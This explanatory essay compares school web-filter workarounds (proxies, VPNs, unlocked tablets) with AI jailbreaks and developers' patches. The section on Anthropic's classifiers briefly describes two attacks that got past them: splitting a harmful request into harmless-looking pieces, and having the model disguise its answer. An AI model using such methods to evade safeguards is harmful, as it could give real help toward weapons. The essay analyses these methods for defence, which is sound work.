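# School Web Filters, Student Workarounds and the Patching of AI Jailbreaks

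## What school web filters and AI safeguards have in common

A web filter is software that allows or blocks each page a user requests. American schools began installing filters in the late 1990s, and nearly every public school now runs one. Students have looked for ways around them for just as long. A workaround is any method a student uses to reach material that the school has set its filter to block. When a school learns of one, its technicians or the filter's maker usually try to block it.

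Companies that build AI models now do much the same work as schools. They use safeguards, which are measures meant to stop a model from giving harmful help, such as help with making a weapon. Some users find inputs, called jailbreaks, that get the help anyway. The companies patch jailbreaks as they learn of them, often one or a few at a time. Schools are worth studying because they have done this work for nearly thirty years, and AI companies for only a few. How far the schools' experience applies to AI depends on how the two kinds of defence work.

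### How a web filter decides

In the simplest test, the filter compares the requested page's address with a list of forbidden addresses and blocks any match. A stricter version blocks every site except those on an approved list.

No school could catalogue the whole web itself, so filter makers sell category databases. The maker sorts sites into categories such as gambling, games, pornography and social media, and the school chooses which ones to block. The filter looks up each site in the database, so a site the maker has not yet sorted has no category. The school must either allow all such sites or block them all.

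Content inspection examines the page itself, or the traffic that carries it, for words, images or patterns that suggest forbidden material, so it can catch a page that nobody has listed. It also makes mistakes. A crude word test, for example, cannot tell a page about breast cancer from pornography. And it works only where the filter can read the traffic. Most schools combine several tests and run them in more than one place: where the network looks up a site's name, in the firewall between the school and the internet, or in a browser extension tied to the student's account, which keeps working when the student takes the laptop home.

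A proxy is an outside server that fetches pages for the user. The student's computer sends a request to the proxy, and the filter allows it because the proxy's address isn't on its list of blocked addresses. The proxy then fetches the forbidden page and passes it back. Even an accurate address list fails here, because the filter never receives a request for the forbidden site. A VPN, or virtual private network, is an encrypted connection to an outside server that hides from the local network what the user visits. It defeats an address list for the same reason, and it also defeats content inspection on the network because the encrypted traffic is unreadable.

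The school can add the proxy's address to its list, but that works only until the student finds another proxy. It also can't assume that every such tool is made for mischief. SWGfL's *Filtering and monitoring*, advice from a British online-safety charity, notes that developers built VPNs to protect privacy. British guidance has treated handling these workarounds as part of a filter's job since 2018. The UK Safer Internet Centre's *Appropriate filtering* tells schools to check how well a product can identify and manage VPNs, proxies and two newer privacy techniques that encrypt parts of a web request filters used to read. The current edition, *Appropriate Filtering for Education settings* (2026), says that no filtering system can be 100% effective.

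### Why nearly every American public school has one

The Children's Internet Protection Act, which Congress passed in December 2000, requires schools to install a filter only if they want certain federal discounts. The discounts come from E-Rate, a federal program that since the late 1990s has reduced what schools and libraries pay for internet service and the equipment that carries it inside the building. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Universal Service Fund's E-Rate Program* (2026), the discounts range from 20% to 90%, with the largest going to the poorest communities, and total between $2.5 billion and $3 billion a year. To get them for internet access or internal connections, a school must certify that it enforces an internet safety policy that includes what the Act calls a "technology protection measure". *CIPA*, guidance from USAC, the company that administers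 E-Rate, defines this as "a specific technology that blocks or filters internet access".

The Act requires schools to block only visual depictions that are obscene, child pornography or, where people under 17 use the computers, "harmful to minors". A picture is harmful to minors only if it appeals to a prurient interest, depicts sexual acts or nudity in a way that is patently offensive for minors, and lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value for them. The Act does not require schools to block text or games. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which oversees E-Rate, decided in 2011 that it does not require them to block social networks either. The school board or another local authority decides what else is inappropriate, so blocking a games site is a local decision. The Act also requires schools to monitor what minors do online, though the FCC's plain-language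 guide, *Children’s Internet Protection Act (CIPA)*, says the Act does not require them to track internet use.

The duty to filter has two limits that matter for workarounds. First, the FCC currently applies the Act only to computers that the school or library owns, so a student's own phone isn't covered, even on the school's network. In its June notice *Ensuring Children’s Safe Use of Screens and E-Rate-Funded Services* (2026), the FCC asks the public whether that is the best reading of the statute, and whether schools should have to filter every device that connects to their network. Second, the documents that USAC tells schools to keep for an audit include a description of the filter and evidence that it was installed and working during the year, but no measure of how many students got past it. A school can therefore keep its discount even if students regularly evade the filter, provided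 the filter is running.

How much did the money do? Surveys by the National Center for Education Statistics (NCES) give a fair idea. NCES's *Internet Access in U.S. Public Schools and Classrooms*, on the survey of 2000, found blocking or filtering software in 74% of the schools that had an acceptable use policy. *Technologies and Procedures to Prevent Student Access to Inappropriate Material*, on the 2001 survey, put the figure at 87% of schools that took any steps to control access, and Parsad and Jones (2005), in *Internet Access in U.S. Public Schools and Classrooms*, reported 96% for 2003. The base shifts a little between years. As shares of all public schools with internet access, the three figures come to roughly 73%, 84% and 93%. Most connected schools, then, already had filters before the condition took effect in 2001, and the Act's contribution was to bring in most of the rest and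 to make it expensive for any of them to stop. (The surveys cannot separate the Act from other causes, such as worried parents or cheaper software, but the timing fits.)

In *E-rate Keeps Schools and Libraries Connected*, Funds For Learning, a consultancy that works on E-Rate applications, counts 96,416 of the country's 100,083 public schools (96.3%) in the program, against 32.3% of private schools. School districts received $10.5 billion from E-Rate between 2021 and 2025, according to an analysis by the program's advocates that K-12 Dive reported. CoSN, an association of school technology staff that also supports the program, says 74% of districts would face a major or catastrophic impact without it. The filtering requirement applies only while a school receives the money, and INCOMPAS, a trade association of broadband providers, has argued to the FCC that schools that lost E-Rate funding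 could also lose the legal duty to filter.

### How AI safeguards work

A large language model learns to produce text from an enormous amount of writing, much of it relevant to dangerous subjects. This first stage of training doesn't teach it to refuse requests, so developers add refusal training. They show the model many examples of harmful requests paired with refusals and harmless requests paired with useful answers, and adjust its parameters until it tends to refuse the first kind and answer the second. This tendency is spread across the whole model, so there is no list inside it that an engineer could correct. The model may still answer a harmful request that is phrased very differently from the training examples.

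The second layer of defence is the classifier, a separate model or a test on the main model's internal signals that flags or stops harmful requests and answers. An input classifier checks what the user has written, and an output classifier checks the answer and can cut it off. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, trained its first generation of classifiers on artificial examples that it generated from written rules about what to allow. The rules allowed help with college chemistry homework but not with making chemical weapons. In the company's tests, 86% of jailbreak attempts succeeded against a model that had only its built-in safety training, and 4.4% succeeded once the classifiers were in place. Both rates are for attempts designed to get through, not for ordinary conversations. The classifiers also added 23.7% to the cost of computation and raised the share of harmless questions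 that Claude refused by 0.38%.

A classifier is closest to the kind of web filter that inspects content, because it judges the material passing through rather than checking addresses against a list. A VPN defeats content inspection by making the material unreadable to the filter, and some jailbreaks similarly defeat a classifier by disguising the material. Refusal training has no real counterpart in schools, because a model trained to refuse is both the source of the dangerous material and the first barrier in front of it, whereas a web page does not screen the students who try to open it.

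### Narrow and broad patches

A narrow patch stops one known workaround or jailbreak and little else, as when a school adds a single proxy's address to its block list. A broad patch stops a whole family of them, including ones nobody has seen yet. For example, a school that lets students install only approved programs on its laptops also blocks VPN programs that haven't been written yet. Blocking the filter maker's entire category of proxies falls somewhere between the two, because it stops only the proxies the maker has found.

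A developer who trains an AI model to refuse one reported prompt, in more or less that wording, has likewise made a narrow patch. Anthropic attempted a broader one with its second generation of classifiers. Its testers had found two kinds of attack that still worked. One split a harmful request into pieces that looked harmless separately, and the other got the model to disguise its answer. The engineers traced part of the problem to the use of separate classifiers for input and output, which meant that neither classifier evaluated the two together. They replaced the pair with a single "exchange" classifier that evaluates each answer alongside the request. In tests with human attackers, this cut successful jailbreaks by more than half but required 50% more computation.

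To reduce computing costs, they put a simpler check in front of it. In the final version, this is a probe, a small test on the numbers the model computes internally. The probe screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger check, which decides whether to refuse. A false alarm at the first stage therefore uses some extra computation but does not by itself cause a refusal. The whole system adds about 1% to computing costs, and during a month of real use it refused 0.05% of harmless queries. Across 198,000 attempts, testers found one serious vulnerability and no universal jailbreak, a single method that works on many harmful requests.

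Some patches are broader than others, and it is hard to tell how broad a patch is on the day it is made. An adaptive attacker, who studies the current defence and changes method in response, may show within a week that a patch that looked broad was narrow.

### The two systems side by side

| | School web filters | AI safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Who defends | School districts, with the companies that make their filters | The company that developed the model |
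| Who attacks | Students, mostly after games, video or social media | Anyone with access, from the curious to people who intend serious harm |
| What the defence blocks | Web pages, by address, category or content | Harmful requests and answers, by their meaning |
| Who can issue a repair | The district for its own schools; the filter maker for all its customers | The developer, for every user of a model it hosts; nobody, for copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded |
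| What one success costs | Usually lost class time; sometimes a child's exposure to harmful material | Often little; at worst, real help towards a weapon that could kill many people |

An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards or oversight. The developer can't control the downloaded copy, much as a school can't filter a student's own phone on a mobile connection.

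### The argument from schools to AI

The case for expecting AI companies to go the way of schools has four premises.

1. Many routes lead to the blocked material, and each repair closes only a few of them.
2. Once one person has found a workaround, many others can use it.
3. Tighter blocking burdens legitimate users.
4. AI companies resemble schools in the respects on which the first three premises depend.

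Repairing safeguards will therefore not be enough for AI companies, and they will also supervise users. They will watch what users do and respond to the person by warning or teaching them, or by restricting or removing their access.

The argument needs both premises. The first alone implies that the defender is always busy, but not necessarily losing. If finding each new route took as long as closing it, the two sides might stay level for years. The second premise removes that possibility, because one person finds the route and everyone else copies it. The Markup's *Online censorship in schools is more pervasive than expected, new data shows* (2025) gives some sense of the result in schools, reporting a Center for Democracy & Technology survey in which three-quarters of teachers said that students use workarounds.

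A defender could still answer the first two premises by blocking far more. A school could allow only twenty approved sites, and an AI company could have its model decline every question about chemistry. The third premise, which concerns overblocking (the blocking of legitimate material or requests), is meant to rule this out. About 70% of the teachers and students in the same survey said that filters already get in the way of assignments. For the argument to work, this burden must grow quickly enough that the defender stops adding restrictions before every route is blocked.

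The inference from school filters to AI safeguards depends entirely on the fourth premise, which combines three claims. AI models would have to offer about as many workarounds as the web does, users would have to share jailbreaks as easily as students share the name of a proxy, and refusals would have to annoy paying customers at least as much as blocked pages annoy students. If any of these claims is false, the conclusion is weaker, though the evidence about schools is unaffected.

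The premises support the two parts of the conclusion unequally. Whether repair "suffices" depends on the standard. A school may be satisfied if most students stay on task most of the time, while a company guarding against weapons development may regard a single successful jailbreak as too many. The prediction of supervision needs a further step, because an institution whose blocking sometimes fails could also tolerate the failures or withdraw the service. *Blocking and Filtering Considerations* (Barnes, 2016), an overview for the Internet Architecture Board, describes restrictions ranging from informally enforced acceptable use policies to technical blocking. Schools have used both ends of that range, and in the argument this is a sign that AI companies will too.

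## How school filtering and student workarounds developed, 1996 to 2026

In the 1990s the US Congress twice made it a crime to publish indecent material online where children could see it. Courts ruled both laws unconstitutional, as Turner recounts in *An investigation into the efficacy of URL content filtering systems* (2021). The remaining option was to block the material where children would receive it, and schools were an obvious place to do that.

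EdTech Magazine's *The Internet Filtering Battlefield* (2008), written from inside the technology department of Modesto, California's school district, dates the first attempts to bypass internet filters to more than ten years earlier, so to 1997 or before.

### Address lists

The first filters relied mainly on lists of addresses, usually kept by outside bodies. In Britain, Becta (2002), a survey by the government's agency for school technology, found that only 28 schools, 5% of the total, had no filter. Of all schools, 62% said that their local education authority did the filtering, 38% named their internet provider and 25% had their own system (some gave more than one answer). About one in nine used a "walled garden", which admits only an approved set of sites.

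Early workarounds relied on the same page being available at several addresses. Search engines and web archives, for example, kept copies of pages, and blocklists that named only the original address missed the copies. Filter makers responded by blocking access to all such copies, and by 2008 most commercial filters did so. This worked fairly well because only a few services kept copies on that scale. Proxies were harder to block because, in principle, any computer with an unfiltered connection could become one.

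### The Circumventor alarm of 2003

Setting up a proxy required expertise until the spring of 2003, when a free program called Circumventor appeared. It turned an ordinary home computer into a private proxy within a few minutes, and a student could then use the proxy from school.

*Anti-Censorship Tool Would Evade Porn Filters* (Trotter, 2003) reports that the American government's International Broadcasting Bureau, which oversaw Voice of America's web services, hired the programmer Bennett Haselton to write a tool for getting past government censorship. The tool was meant for people in countries such as China and Cuba, whose governments blocked foreign news. Haselton had founded Peacefire, a group that opposed web censorship even for schoolchildren, and he told journalists that the program would also get past the filters in nearly all American schools. The Bureau's program manager replied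 that the software was still a test version and that the Bureau did not want to spend taxpayers' money on helping people look at pornography.

David Burt, a spokesman for N2H2, whose Bess filter was common in schools, said the company would detect a Circumventor computer once "a substantial number of people" used it. But he conceded that a student who set one up at home for ten friends could probably get around the filter. Haselton thought filter makers could defeat the Circumventor program itself, but that doing so would take a few months and require every school to install an upgrade.

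When Trotter wrote in May 2003, nobody had reported a student using Circumventor in a school, but some school technology staff were discussing it and drawing different lessons. Doug Johnson, who ran technology for the 7,000-student district in Mankato, Minnesota, was more worried about filters blocking useful material. His district filtered only as much as the law required and kept one unfiltered computer in each school's media centre, where staff could see it.

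### Web proxies, 2004 to 2010

The tool that students took up in large numbers was the public web proxy, which was simpler than Circumventor. It is a website where the user types the address of a blocked page into a box, and it needs no installation and no computer at home. When a BBC reporter asked one British secondary school class in early 2010 who had heard of proxy servers, every student raised a hand.

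Students' reasons for bypassing filters also changed. EdTech Magazine's writer recalled that around 2003 most students who tried to bypass the filter wanted pornography and other inappropriate content. By 2008 the most common reason students gave was social networking. One fifth-grader in Modesto had tried to reach MySpace, which set a minimum age of 14.

Schools at first responded by blocking proxies one address at a time. In Tes' *Cat and mouse mischief*, a manager in Cumbria, in the north of England, said that the county had blocked 11,000 proxy sites in twelve months, about 30 a day, and that ten more appeared for each one it blocked, though the ten was presumably a figure of speech. The BBC's *Pupils 'bypassing school internet security'* reports that M86 Security, a company that monitored such sites, was tracking 7,111 proxies in 2006 and 91,490 in 2009. This thirteenfold rise may partly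 reflect better searching, and it doesn't measure how many pupils used proxies, but it gives an idea of how long the block lists had become.

No school could keep a list of proxies by hand, so filter makers took over the work and treated proxies as a category, like gambling or games. Because public proxies had to advertise to attract users, the makers could usually find a new one and update their databases within days. Some of their employees joined the mailing lists that announced new proxies to students.

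Private proxies of the Circumventor kind were not advertised, so the category databases missed them as free software for running them spread. Several large filter makers then began looking for the recognisable sequence of exchanges between a browser and a proxy, which allowed their filters to identify even unlisted proxies. This patch was much broader than blocking listed addresses because it tested how the traffic behaved rather than where it was going.

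Proxies then began to encrypt the exchange, which hid the sequence. According to EdTech Magazine, the filtering servers of 2008 had nowhere near enough processing power to decrypt the traffic as it passed. Districts couldn't block all encrypted traffic either, because they used encrypted sites for their own daily business. Filter makers found a partial solution in certificates, the credentials with which an encrypted site proves its identity. Many encrypted proxies had no valid certificate, so the filter could block them without decrypting anything. In the article's view, this was enough to put schools ahead "for the time being". But when Modesto used the strictest setting, it found almost immediately that it had also blocked several government agencies it dealt with, because they had set up their certificates incorrectly.

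British schools had the same choices. In ITPro's *Kids bypass school internet security controls*, Becta said suppliers' solutions ranged from blocking a basic list of known proxies to blocking all the associated encrypted traffic. It warned that stricter blocking could cut off a school's own webmail or learning platform. The agency did not think technology alone could solve the problem.

Most of the pupils the BBC interviewed said newer systems had made it harder to find a working proxy, though they meant to keep trying. One said that everyone knew at least four proxies and moved to the next when the school blocked one. Four years later, THE Journal's *Schools Still Swatting Anonymous Proxy Usage* (2014) reported a survey in which school technology staff were still struggling to keep up. Its recommendations included filters that could recognise proxies in real time, rules against using them,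 and enforcement based on usage records.

### How many students used them

During these years SmoothWall, a company that sells web filters, told the press that as many as half of British 13- to 17-year-olds had used a proxy to reach sites their school blocked. Kobie's *Kids use proxies to outsmart school tech* reports that the company was citing research from the Department for Children, Schools and Families, then England's education ministry, but gives no title or date for the research.

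SmoothWall had also run its own poll, in which 49% of 13- to 17-year-olds admitted using "illicit tools" to reach blocked sites at school, according to ITPro. Schaffhauser (2008), in *UK Schools Still Need Help Guaranteeing Web Safety*, described it as an informal poll that the company had posted on Facebook. The "government research" covered the same age range and reported almost the same figure. It was most likely SmoothWall's poll, misattributed to the ministry, although the ministry could have had a similar finding of its own.

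If so, the figure is weak. The poll reached teenagers who were on Facebook and chose to answer, and social networks were what most students were trying to reach. Other estimates from the period are far lower. Tes reported that researchers at Securus Software, which makes monitoring systems, thought about 4% of pupils were deliberately misusing school computers. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, later found that 18% of 12- to 15-year-olds knew how to bypass internet filters, according to Tech Monitor. More children should know how to bypass filters than have done it, so 18% is hard to reconcile with a half, even allowing for the younger age group.

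Most of the other figures measure how worried people were about proxies. iTnews' *IT managers remain concerned about anonymous proxies* reports on a 2009 survey by Bloxx, another filter maker, in which 90% of technology managers in education called proxies a problem, compared with 51% in private companies. The survey answers don't show how many students used proxies, since a manager could call them a problem whether three students used them or three hundred.

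### One school's logs

For a master's thesis at Edith Cowan University, Turner counted what the filter at one Western Australian high school had let through. The school's more than 1,000 connected devices all reached the web through this single filter, which checked each request against a list of 1,393 blocked sites and recorded the outcome. Turner collected the records from late August to December 2010 and from early August to December 2011. Turner removed the entries from staff, outside users and automatic system accounts, then searched the remaining student requests, 41.5 million from 2010 and 30.5 million from 2011, for every site on the block list.

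Students' computers requested listed sites about 4.7 million times in the first period and about 3 million times in the second, roughly a tenth of all requests. The filter refused every request that went directly to a listed site. Yet 56% of the requests for listed sites succeeded in 2010 and 39% in 2011, all of them through a second proxy server further up the network. The filter passed these requests on because that server was not on its list, and the server used a different list.

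| | 2010 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct requests for listed sites that the filter refused | 100% | 100% |
| All requests for listed sites that succeeded | 56% | 39% |
| Students who reached at least one listed site | 95% (1,589 of 1,672) | 86% (1,523 of 1,771) |
| All student traffic that went through the second server | 96% | 36% |

(For 2011 the thesis also gives a higher count of successful students, 1,752, without explaining the difference.)

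The last row of the table makes it unlikely that nearly every student in the school was deliberately getting around the filter. In 2010 almost all student traffic went through the second server, including requests for sites that the school allowed, which required no workaround. Turner suspected that some tool or setting on the computers sent everything that way automatically, and that many students had no idea. In addition, about a third of the requests for listed sites in 2010 were for four advertising and tracking services, which a browser contacts by itself when it loads a page that uses them. A student who only read a permitted page on one of these computers could therefore count as having got past the filter.

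Some students were certainly trying to get around the filters. The 2010 records contain more than 400,000 requests for two web proxies on the block list, both advertised partly as ways around school restrictions. The logs cannot be used to tell these students from the rest, and Turner did not claim that they could.

The school could have closed the route with one small change, such as adding the second server's address to the list, but it didn't because nobody was examining the logs. The staff were not watching the filter closely either. Between the two periods, a new employee experimented with its configuration, which made it ineffective and stopped the logging. The fault lasted until Turner pointed it out on a scheduled visit, leaving a seven-month gap in the data.

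The thesis covers one school and one product, more than a decade ago, and Turner warned against generalising from it. The gap obscures the cause of the fall between 2010 and 2011. Late in 2011, a network change also let computers reach the second server directly, so some traffic no longer appeared in the records. Even so, the thesis is a useful correction to the way people usually test filters, because this filter would have scored perfectly in a laboratory test that sent it a list of forbidden addresses.

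### Tablets and laptops, 2010 to 2014

Until then, the school's network had been the natural place for a filter because students' computers were on it. Coffey (2026) notes that on January 1, 2010, neither the iPad nor the Chromebook existed, and students used school computers in a lab or the library. Within a few years, districts were giving each student a device to take home. A tablet taken home was no longer behind the school's filter, so districts had to put restrictions on the device itself.

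Some of these restrictions lasted only briefly. In Greenwood, Indiana, hundreds of students reprogrammed their school tablets on the day they received them, according to The Hechinger Report, a nonprofit American education news organisation.

The Los Angeles school district, the second largest in the country, planned to give every student an iPad within a year as part of a $1 billion technology plan. Roosevelt High School was among the first to get them. *L.A. students breach school iPads' security* (Los Angeles Times, 2013) reports that nearly 300 students there took exactly one week to remove the restrictions, then used Facebook, sent tweets and streamed music. Students at two other schools did the same on a smaller scale. *Why L.A. Students Hacked Into iPads*, a report by Sanders for NPR, gives a lower figure of almost 200 students across the district. Removing the restrictions took little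 skill. One senior said that students had taken the tablets home and found that "they can't do anything with them".

The district immediately stopped students from taking the tablets home. Two senior administrators wrote in a memo that students who had removed the restrictions could download and browse anything once they were outside the district's network. The head of the school police suggested delaying the whole distribution before the method spread to other campuses through social media. Officials considered buying a new security program or limiting home use to the curriculum materials already installed on the tablets. Apple was working on a fix, but the district did not expect it before late December. Within days, the district had taken iPads back from students at Roosevelt and Westchester High until further notice (Blume, 2013).

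The students had switched off the part of the device that enforced the rules, so a longer block list would not have helped. The district had to find a way to stop them from changing the device's settings.

### Encryption and the managed device

Encryption pushed schools in the same direction. In 2008, mainly banks, shops, webmail services and some proxies encrypted their pages. Over the following decade, most of the web began to do so. A filter on the network could often still tell which site a student was visiting, but it could no longer read the page unless it decrypted the traffic on the way. For that to work, the student's device must be set to trust the filter. A school can arrange this on a computer it controls, but not easily on anyone else's.

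The managed Chromebook suited schools well for this reason. It is an inexpensive laptop built around Google's browser, and the district sets the rules for all of its Chromebooks from one console, including which browser extensions students may install and whether they may change the network settings. A ban on installing extensions also blocks VPN extensions.

Saasyan's *Student Filter Bypass What Every School Should Know*, from an Australian company that sells school filters, recommends this kind of restriction, including limits on extensions, developer tools and unauthorised proxy settings. It also advises schools to watch for unusual traffic as well as forbidden sites. It is also an advertisement, but it openly lists what still gets through. Some websites that students need for programming classes can also host a proxy, some ordinary applications have a built-in browser, and students sometimes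 get hold of a staff member's saved password. A school can't remove the first two without removing something it wants students to use. A student with a teacher's password doesn't need to bypass the filter, because it applies the teacher's permissions.

Schools have added these methods to their address lists and categories without giving those up.

### AI against proxies, 2025 and 2026

In 2026 a reporter for The Hechinger Report interviewed more than 45 parents, educators and experts across the United States about what children were doing on school devices. The resulting article, *Schools try to block kids from accessing dangerous content and games online*, focuses on elementary schools. Third graders had used shared documents to collect inappropriate pictures and to message one another throughout the day. Others had watched football videos or played a game in which a "corpse-like grandmother"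 chases the player with a bloody baseball bat. A second grader searched for a sexually explicit term and got an encyclopedia page with pictures. The districts where this happened all had filters and other safeguards.

Parents reported that some of these children had found ways around blocks to play a game about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. The article presents the children as outsmarting the filters, but several of its examples required no outsmarting. The filter allowed the encyclopedia page, and the school had provided the shared documents. A second grader in Pennsylvania said that the games her friends played were usually "just there", already on the computer. Schools had not chosen, or had not thought, to block these things, so a seven-year-old could use them without knowing what a proxy is. The interviews can't establish how common the behaviour is, since parents with a complaint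 are more likely to talk to a reporter.

Students also evaded filters deliberately, and other people did much of the technical work for them. In a follow-up piece, The Hechinger Report described a life-simulation game website that advertised its use of a proxy and invited students to play on their school Chromebooks. Another site could replace the game on the screen with a page of fake maths notes. The reporter also found a document with dozens of links to unblocked games, stored on a service that schools use every day and do not block.

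Brian Larkin, head of product management at the filter maker GoGuardian, told The Hechinger Report that students were using proxies and hiding games inside websites that looked suitable for school. The company had recently begun using AI to block such workarounds proactively. Staff must find a disguised games site before they can categorise it, whereas a model can examine a site that no one has reported and classify it by purpose. The idea was not new in 2026, since Turner's thesis had already mentioned machine-learning systems trained to recognise proxy sites. GoGuardian gave no figures for how many workarounds its system catches or how many innocent sites it blocks, so its effect is unknown.

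Recent surveys are better than those of 2008, though they still measure different things. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Out of Step* (2025) reports that three-quarters of American teachers say students use workarounds. It draws on surveys of teachers, parents and high school students conducted between June and August 2024. A teacher who knows of one such student can truthfully say yes, so the result shows that workarounds occur in most schools, but not what share of students use them.

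The best evidence for that share is British. Childnet's *Young people's use of VPNs* (2025), based on a nationally representative survey of 2,018 children aged 8 to 17, found that 21% had used a VPN. Filter makers, including Saasyan, like to quote this number. But only 16% of the children who had used a VPN, or about 3% of all the children surveyed, said they did so to get around their school's blocks or monitoring. Far more of the VPN users mentioned privacy, or programmes that were not available in Britain.

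Other surveys found higher general VPN use. DSIT's *Children's circumvention behaviours online* (2026), commissioned by the British government, found that 26% of 11- to 17-year-olds had used a VPN. In 2021 City, University of London reported 46% for 16- and 17-year-olds, a figure that included use of the Tor privacy browser. Both studies were about access to online content in general, such as pornography and age-restricted sites, so neither measured how many students were evading a school filter. The 3% leaves out students who use web proxies or disguised games sites, which need no VPN. The true share is therefore higher, perhaps much higher, but nothing in the British data suggests it is as high as half.

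### What counts as failure

Many of the people involved in this history describe it as thirty years of failure. Whether that is fair depends on what a school wants its filter to achieve. Running a filter is enough to meet the condition for the federal discount, but most schools want the filter to do more.

They want, among other things, to stop children from coming across pornography by accident. Johnson, the technology director in Mankato, thought that filters gave people "a false sense of security", but agreed that they spared students and teachers the nuisance of running into pornography during research. Such accidents are common. In the DSIT survey, 40% of the children who had recently seen explicit sexual content had come across it while scrolling, while 25% had been searching for it. A child who isn't looking for pornography has no reason to use a workaround, so it hardly matters here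 that proxies can get past the filter.

The Oxford Internet Institute found that home filters did not appear to reduce young people's unpleasant experiences online, and that children who could bypass the filters fared no differently. These experiences included messages from strangers and frightening videos, many of which would reach a child through sites that home filters allow. Schools often block those sites altogether, so the finding may not apply in schools, but it is still a reason not to assume that filters protect children.

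Schools also want to discourage the student who tries a games site out of boredom and gives up when it doesn't load. Filters clearly stop many such requests. The Markup's *Schools Were Just Supposed to Block Porn* (2024) draws on records from 16 districts whose filters logged more than 1.9 billion blocks in one month, far more often for games, social media and legitimate schoolwork than for pornography. The total overstates how often filters stopped students, because it includes advertisements and images within pages, which students may never have noticed were missing. The logs also do not record what students did after a block. Some went back to work, and some presumably asked a friend for another site.

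Determined students are harder to stop. Schools have made it more difficult for them to get through, first by blocking proxies as a category, then by recognising proxy traffic, and later by locking laptop settings, but in thirty years they never made it impossible for long. Burt's 2003 concession about a student with a home computer and ten friends would describe a school today with only small changes. A district mainly worried about lost class time can tolerate a few such students, as long as they remain few.

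## When repairing one workaround at a time can keep up

A school could claim to keep up with student workarounds if only a few are open on average, meaning that students can use them and nobody has closed them yet. A stronger claim is that there is almost never one open at all. *Organizational Security Resource Estimation via Vulnerability Queueing* (2026), a paper about flaws in organisations' software, similarly measures both the average number of unfixed flaws and the probability that the number exceeds a set limit. A defender can keep the average low and still have a high probability of exceeding the limit.

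### Rate and delay

Suppose that new workarounds appear at an average rate of *r* a week and that each stays open for an average of *t* weeks. In a year, 52*r* workarounds appear, and their open times add up to 52*rt* weeks. Dividing by the 52 weeks of the year gives the average number open at any moment:

average number open = r × t

It makes no difference here whether the workarounds come evenly or in bursts.

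The chance that at least one is open does depend on the timing. The simplest assumption is that workarounds appear at random, so that one is as likely to turn up in any minute as in any other. Now divide the past into short slices of time. A workaround that is open now must have appeared in one of those slices and lasted until now. For any one slice the chance of this is tiny: *r*, times the length of the slice, times the share of workarounds that last that long. The sum of these chances over all the slices is *rt*, because adding up the shares for every possible age gives the average time open. The chance that no slice left an open workaround is the product of many numbers just below 1, and that product equals *e* (about 2.718) to the power of minus *rt*. Hence:

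chance that at least one is open = 1 − e^(−rt)

Take a school whose students find two new workarounds a week.

| Average time each stays open | Average number open | Chance that at least one is open |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 weeks | 3 | 95% |
| 1 day | 0.29 | 25% |
| About 50 minutes | 0.01 | Just under 1% |

Cutting the repair delay from a week and a half to a day reduces the average number of open workarounds about tenfold. But a student who tries at a random moment still has a one-in-four chance of finding one that works. To get that chance below 1%, the school must close each workaround within about 50 minutes on average, including nights and holidays.

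*t* starts when students can first use the workaround, which may be long before the school hears of it. If reports take a week to arrive, a technician who closes every reported workaround in ten minutes still has a *t* of more than a week. Blocking most workarounds immediately may not help much either. If a filter immediately blocks nine out of ten new proxies and the tenth stays open for fifteen weeks, *t* is still 1.5 weeks, and three proxies are still open on average.

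### Where the assumptions fail

The formula for the chance assumes that workarounds appear at random and at a steady rate, and that the time one repair takes doesn't affect the others. Real attackers and defenders break all of these assumptions, sometimes on purpose.

According to *bypass web filters (websense, 8e6, smartfilter, lightspeed, etc.)*, Peacefire's home page in about 2012, the group mailed its subscribers a new proxy every three or four days. Filter company employees on the mailing list added each proxy to their databases immediately, but most schools and offices took three or four days to update their copies of the block list. So *rt* was about 1. If the proxies had come out at random times, at least one would have been open 63% of the time, but each new one came out at about the time the last one closed, so subscribers nearly always had one that worked.

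Workarounds that open and close in groups have the opposite effect, so at least one is open less often than the formula predicts. Good timings for this come from national censorship. Fifield and Tsai (2016), in *Censors' Delay in Blocking Circumvention Proxies*, checked every 20 minutes for about five months whether computers in China could reach the new proxies built into Tor Browser, a free browser that many people use to get past censorship. Although anyone could read the proxies' addresses in the browser's published code, China's national firewall took 7, 2, 18, 11 and 36 days after release to block the five batches, an average of about 15 days. It blocked all the proxies in a batch at once. Based on the published dates, an average of about 1.2 of these proxies were open at any time over the whole period. The formula would put the chance of at least one being open at 69%, but at least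 one was open only about 42% of the time, because proxies that close together leave longer gaps with none open.

The largest test of the assumptions uses ordinary software flaws. In *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026) examined 4,410 flaws that testers found in 260 open-source projects between 2016 and 2024. New flaws came in bursts, some took far longer to fix than the rest, and the rates changed over the years. Under the simple model, the variance of the number of open flaws should equal its average. The average was about 220 but the variance was 30,930, about 140 times too large, so the backlog was often far above or below 220. Slow repairs alone would not break the formula, which depends only on the average repair time, but they make a bad spell last longer because the same flaws stay open. The average, *r* times *t*, is therefore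 more reliable than the percentages, which are rough.

The simple model also assumes that every repair starts immediately, as if the school had unlimited technicians. With a fixed number of technicians, a burst of new workarounds forms a queue and *t* goes up for all of them. A defender who can only just handle the average load will do badly, because there is no spare capacity for bursts. In one of Yun and colleagues' artificial examples, 100 new flaws appear per unit of time. A defender with just enough capacity to patch 100 suffers 6.79 breaches in that time, and one with twice the capacity suffers 0.29.

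### Blocking proxies by address

Blocking proxies by address fits the model well, because each repair closes only one address. Estimates of *r* depend on who is counting. THE Journal reported in 2014 that the filter maker Bloxx put the number of new proxy sites at thousands a week. If the true figure was 2,000 and a filter maker took a day to block each one, about 286 would be open on average. To keep the chance of any being open below 1%, it would have to block each one in about three seconds. Bloxx had a commercial interest in reporting a large number, but even a tenth of that number would make the stronger kind of keeping up unachievable.

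A single school is in a better position than this suggests, because its *r* is the rate at which its own students learn of new proxies that work there. That may be only a few a week.

PSBA's *Keeping students safe from proxy bypass tools*, from the Welsh public sector's broadband network, warns schools that "new versions appear as quickly as old versions are blocked". A school can be keeping up even when this is true, because the two rates match whenever the number of open proxies is steady, whether it averages 300 or 0.3. If new versions appeared faster than schools could block them, the number open would grow without limit. To tell whether a school is keeping up, one also needs to know how long each proxy stays open.

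### Broad patches

Faster repairs lower *t*, and a broad patch lowers *r* because it also blocks some of the workarounds that would have appeared the following week.

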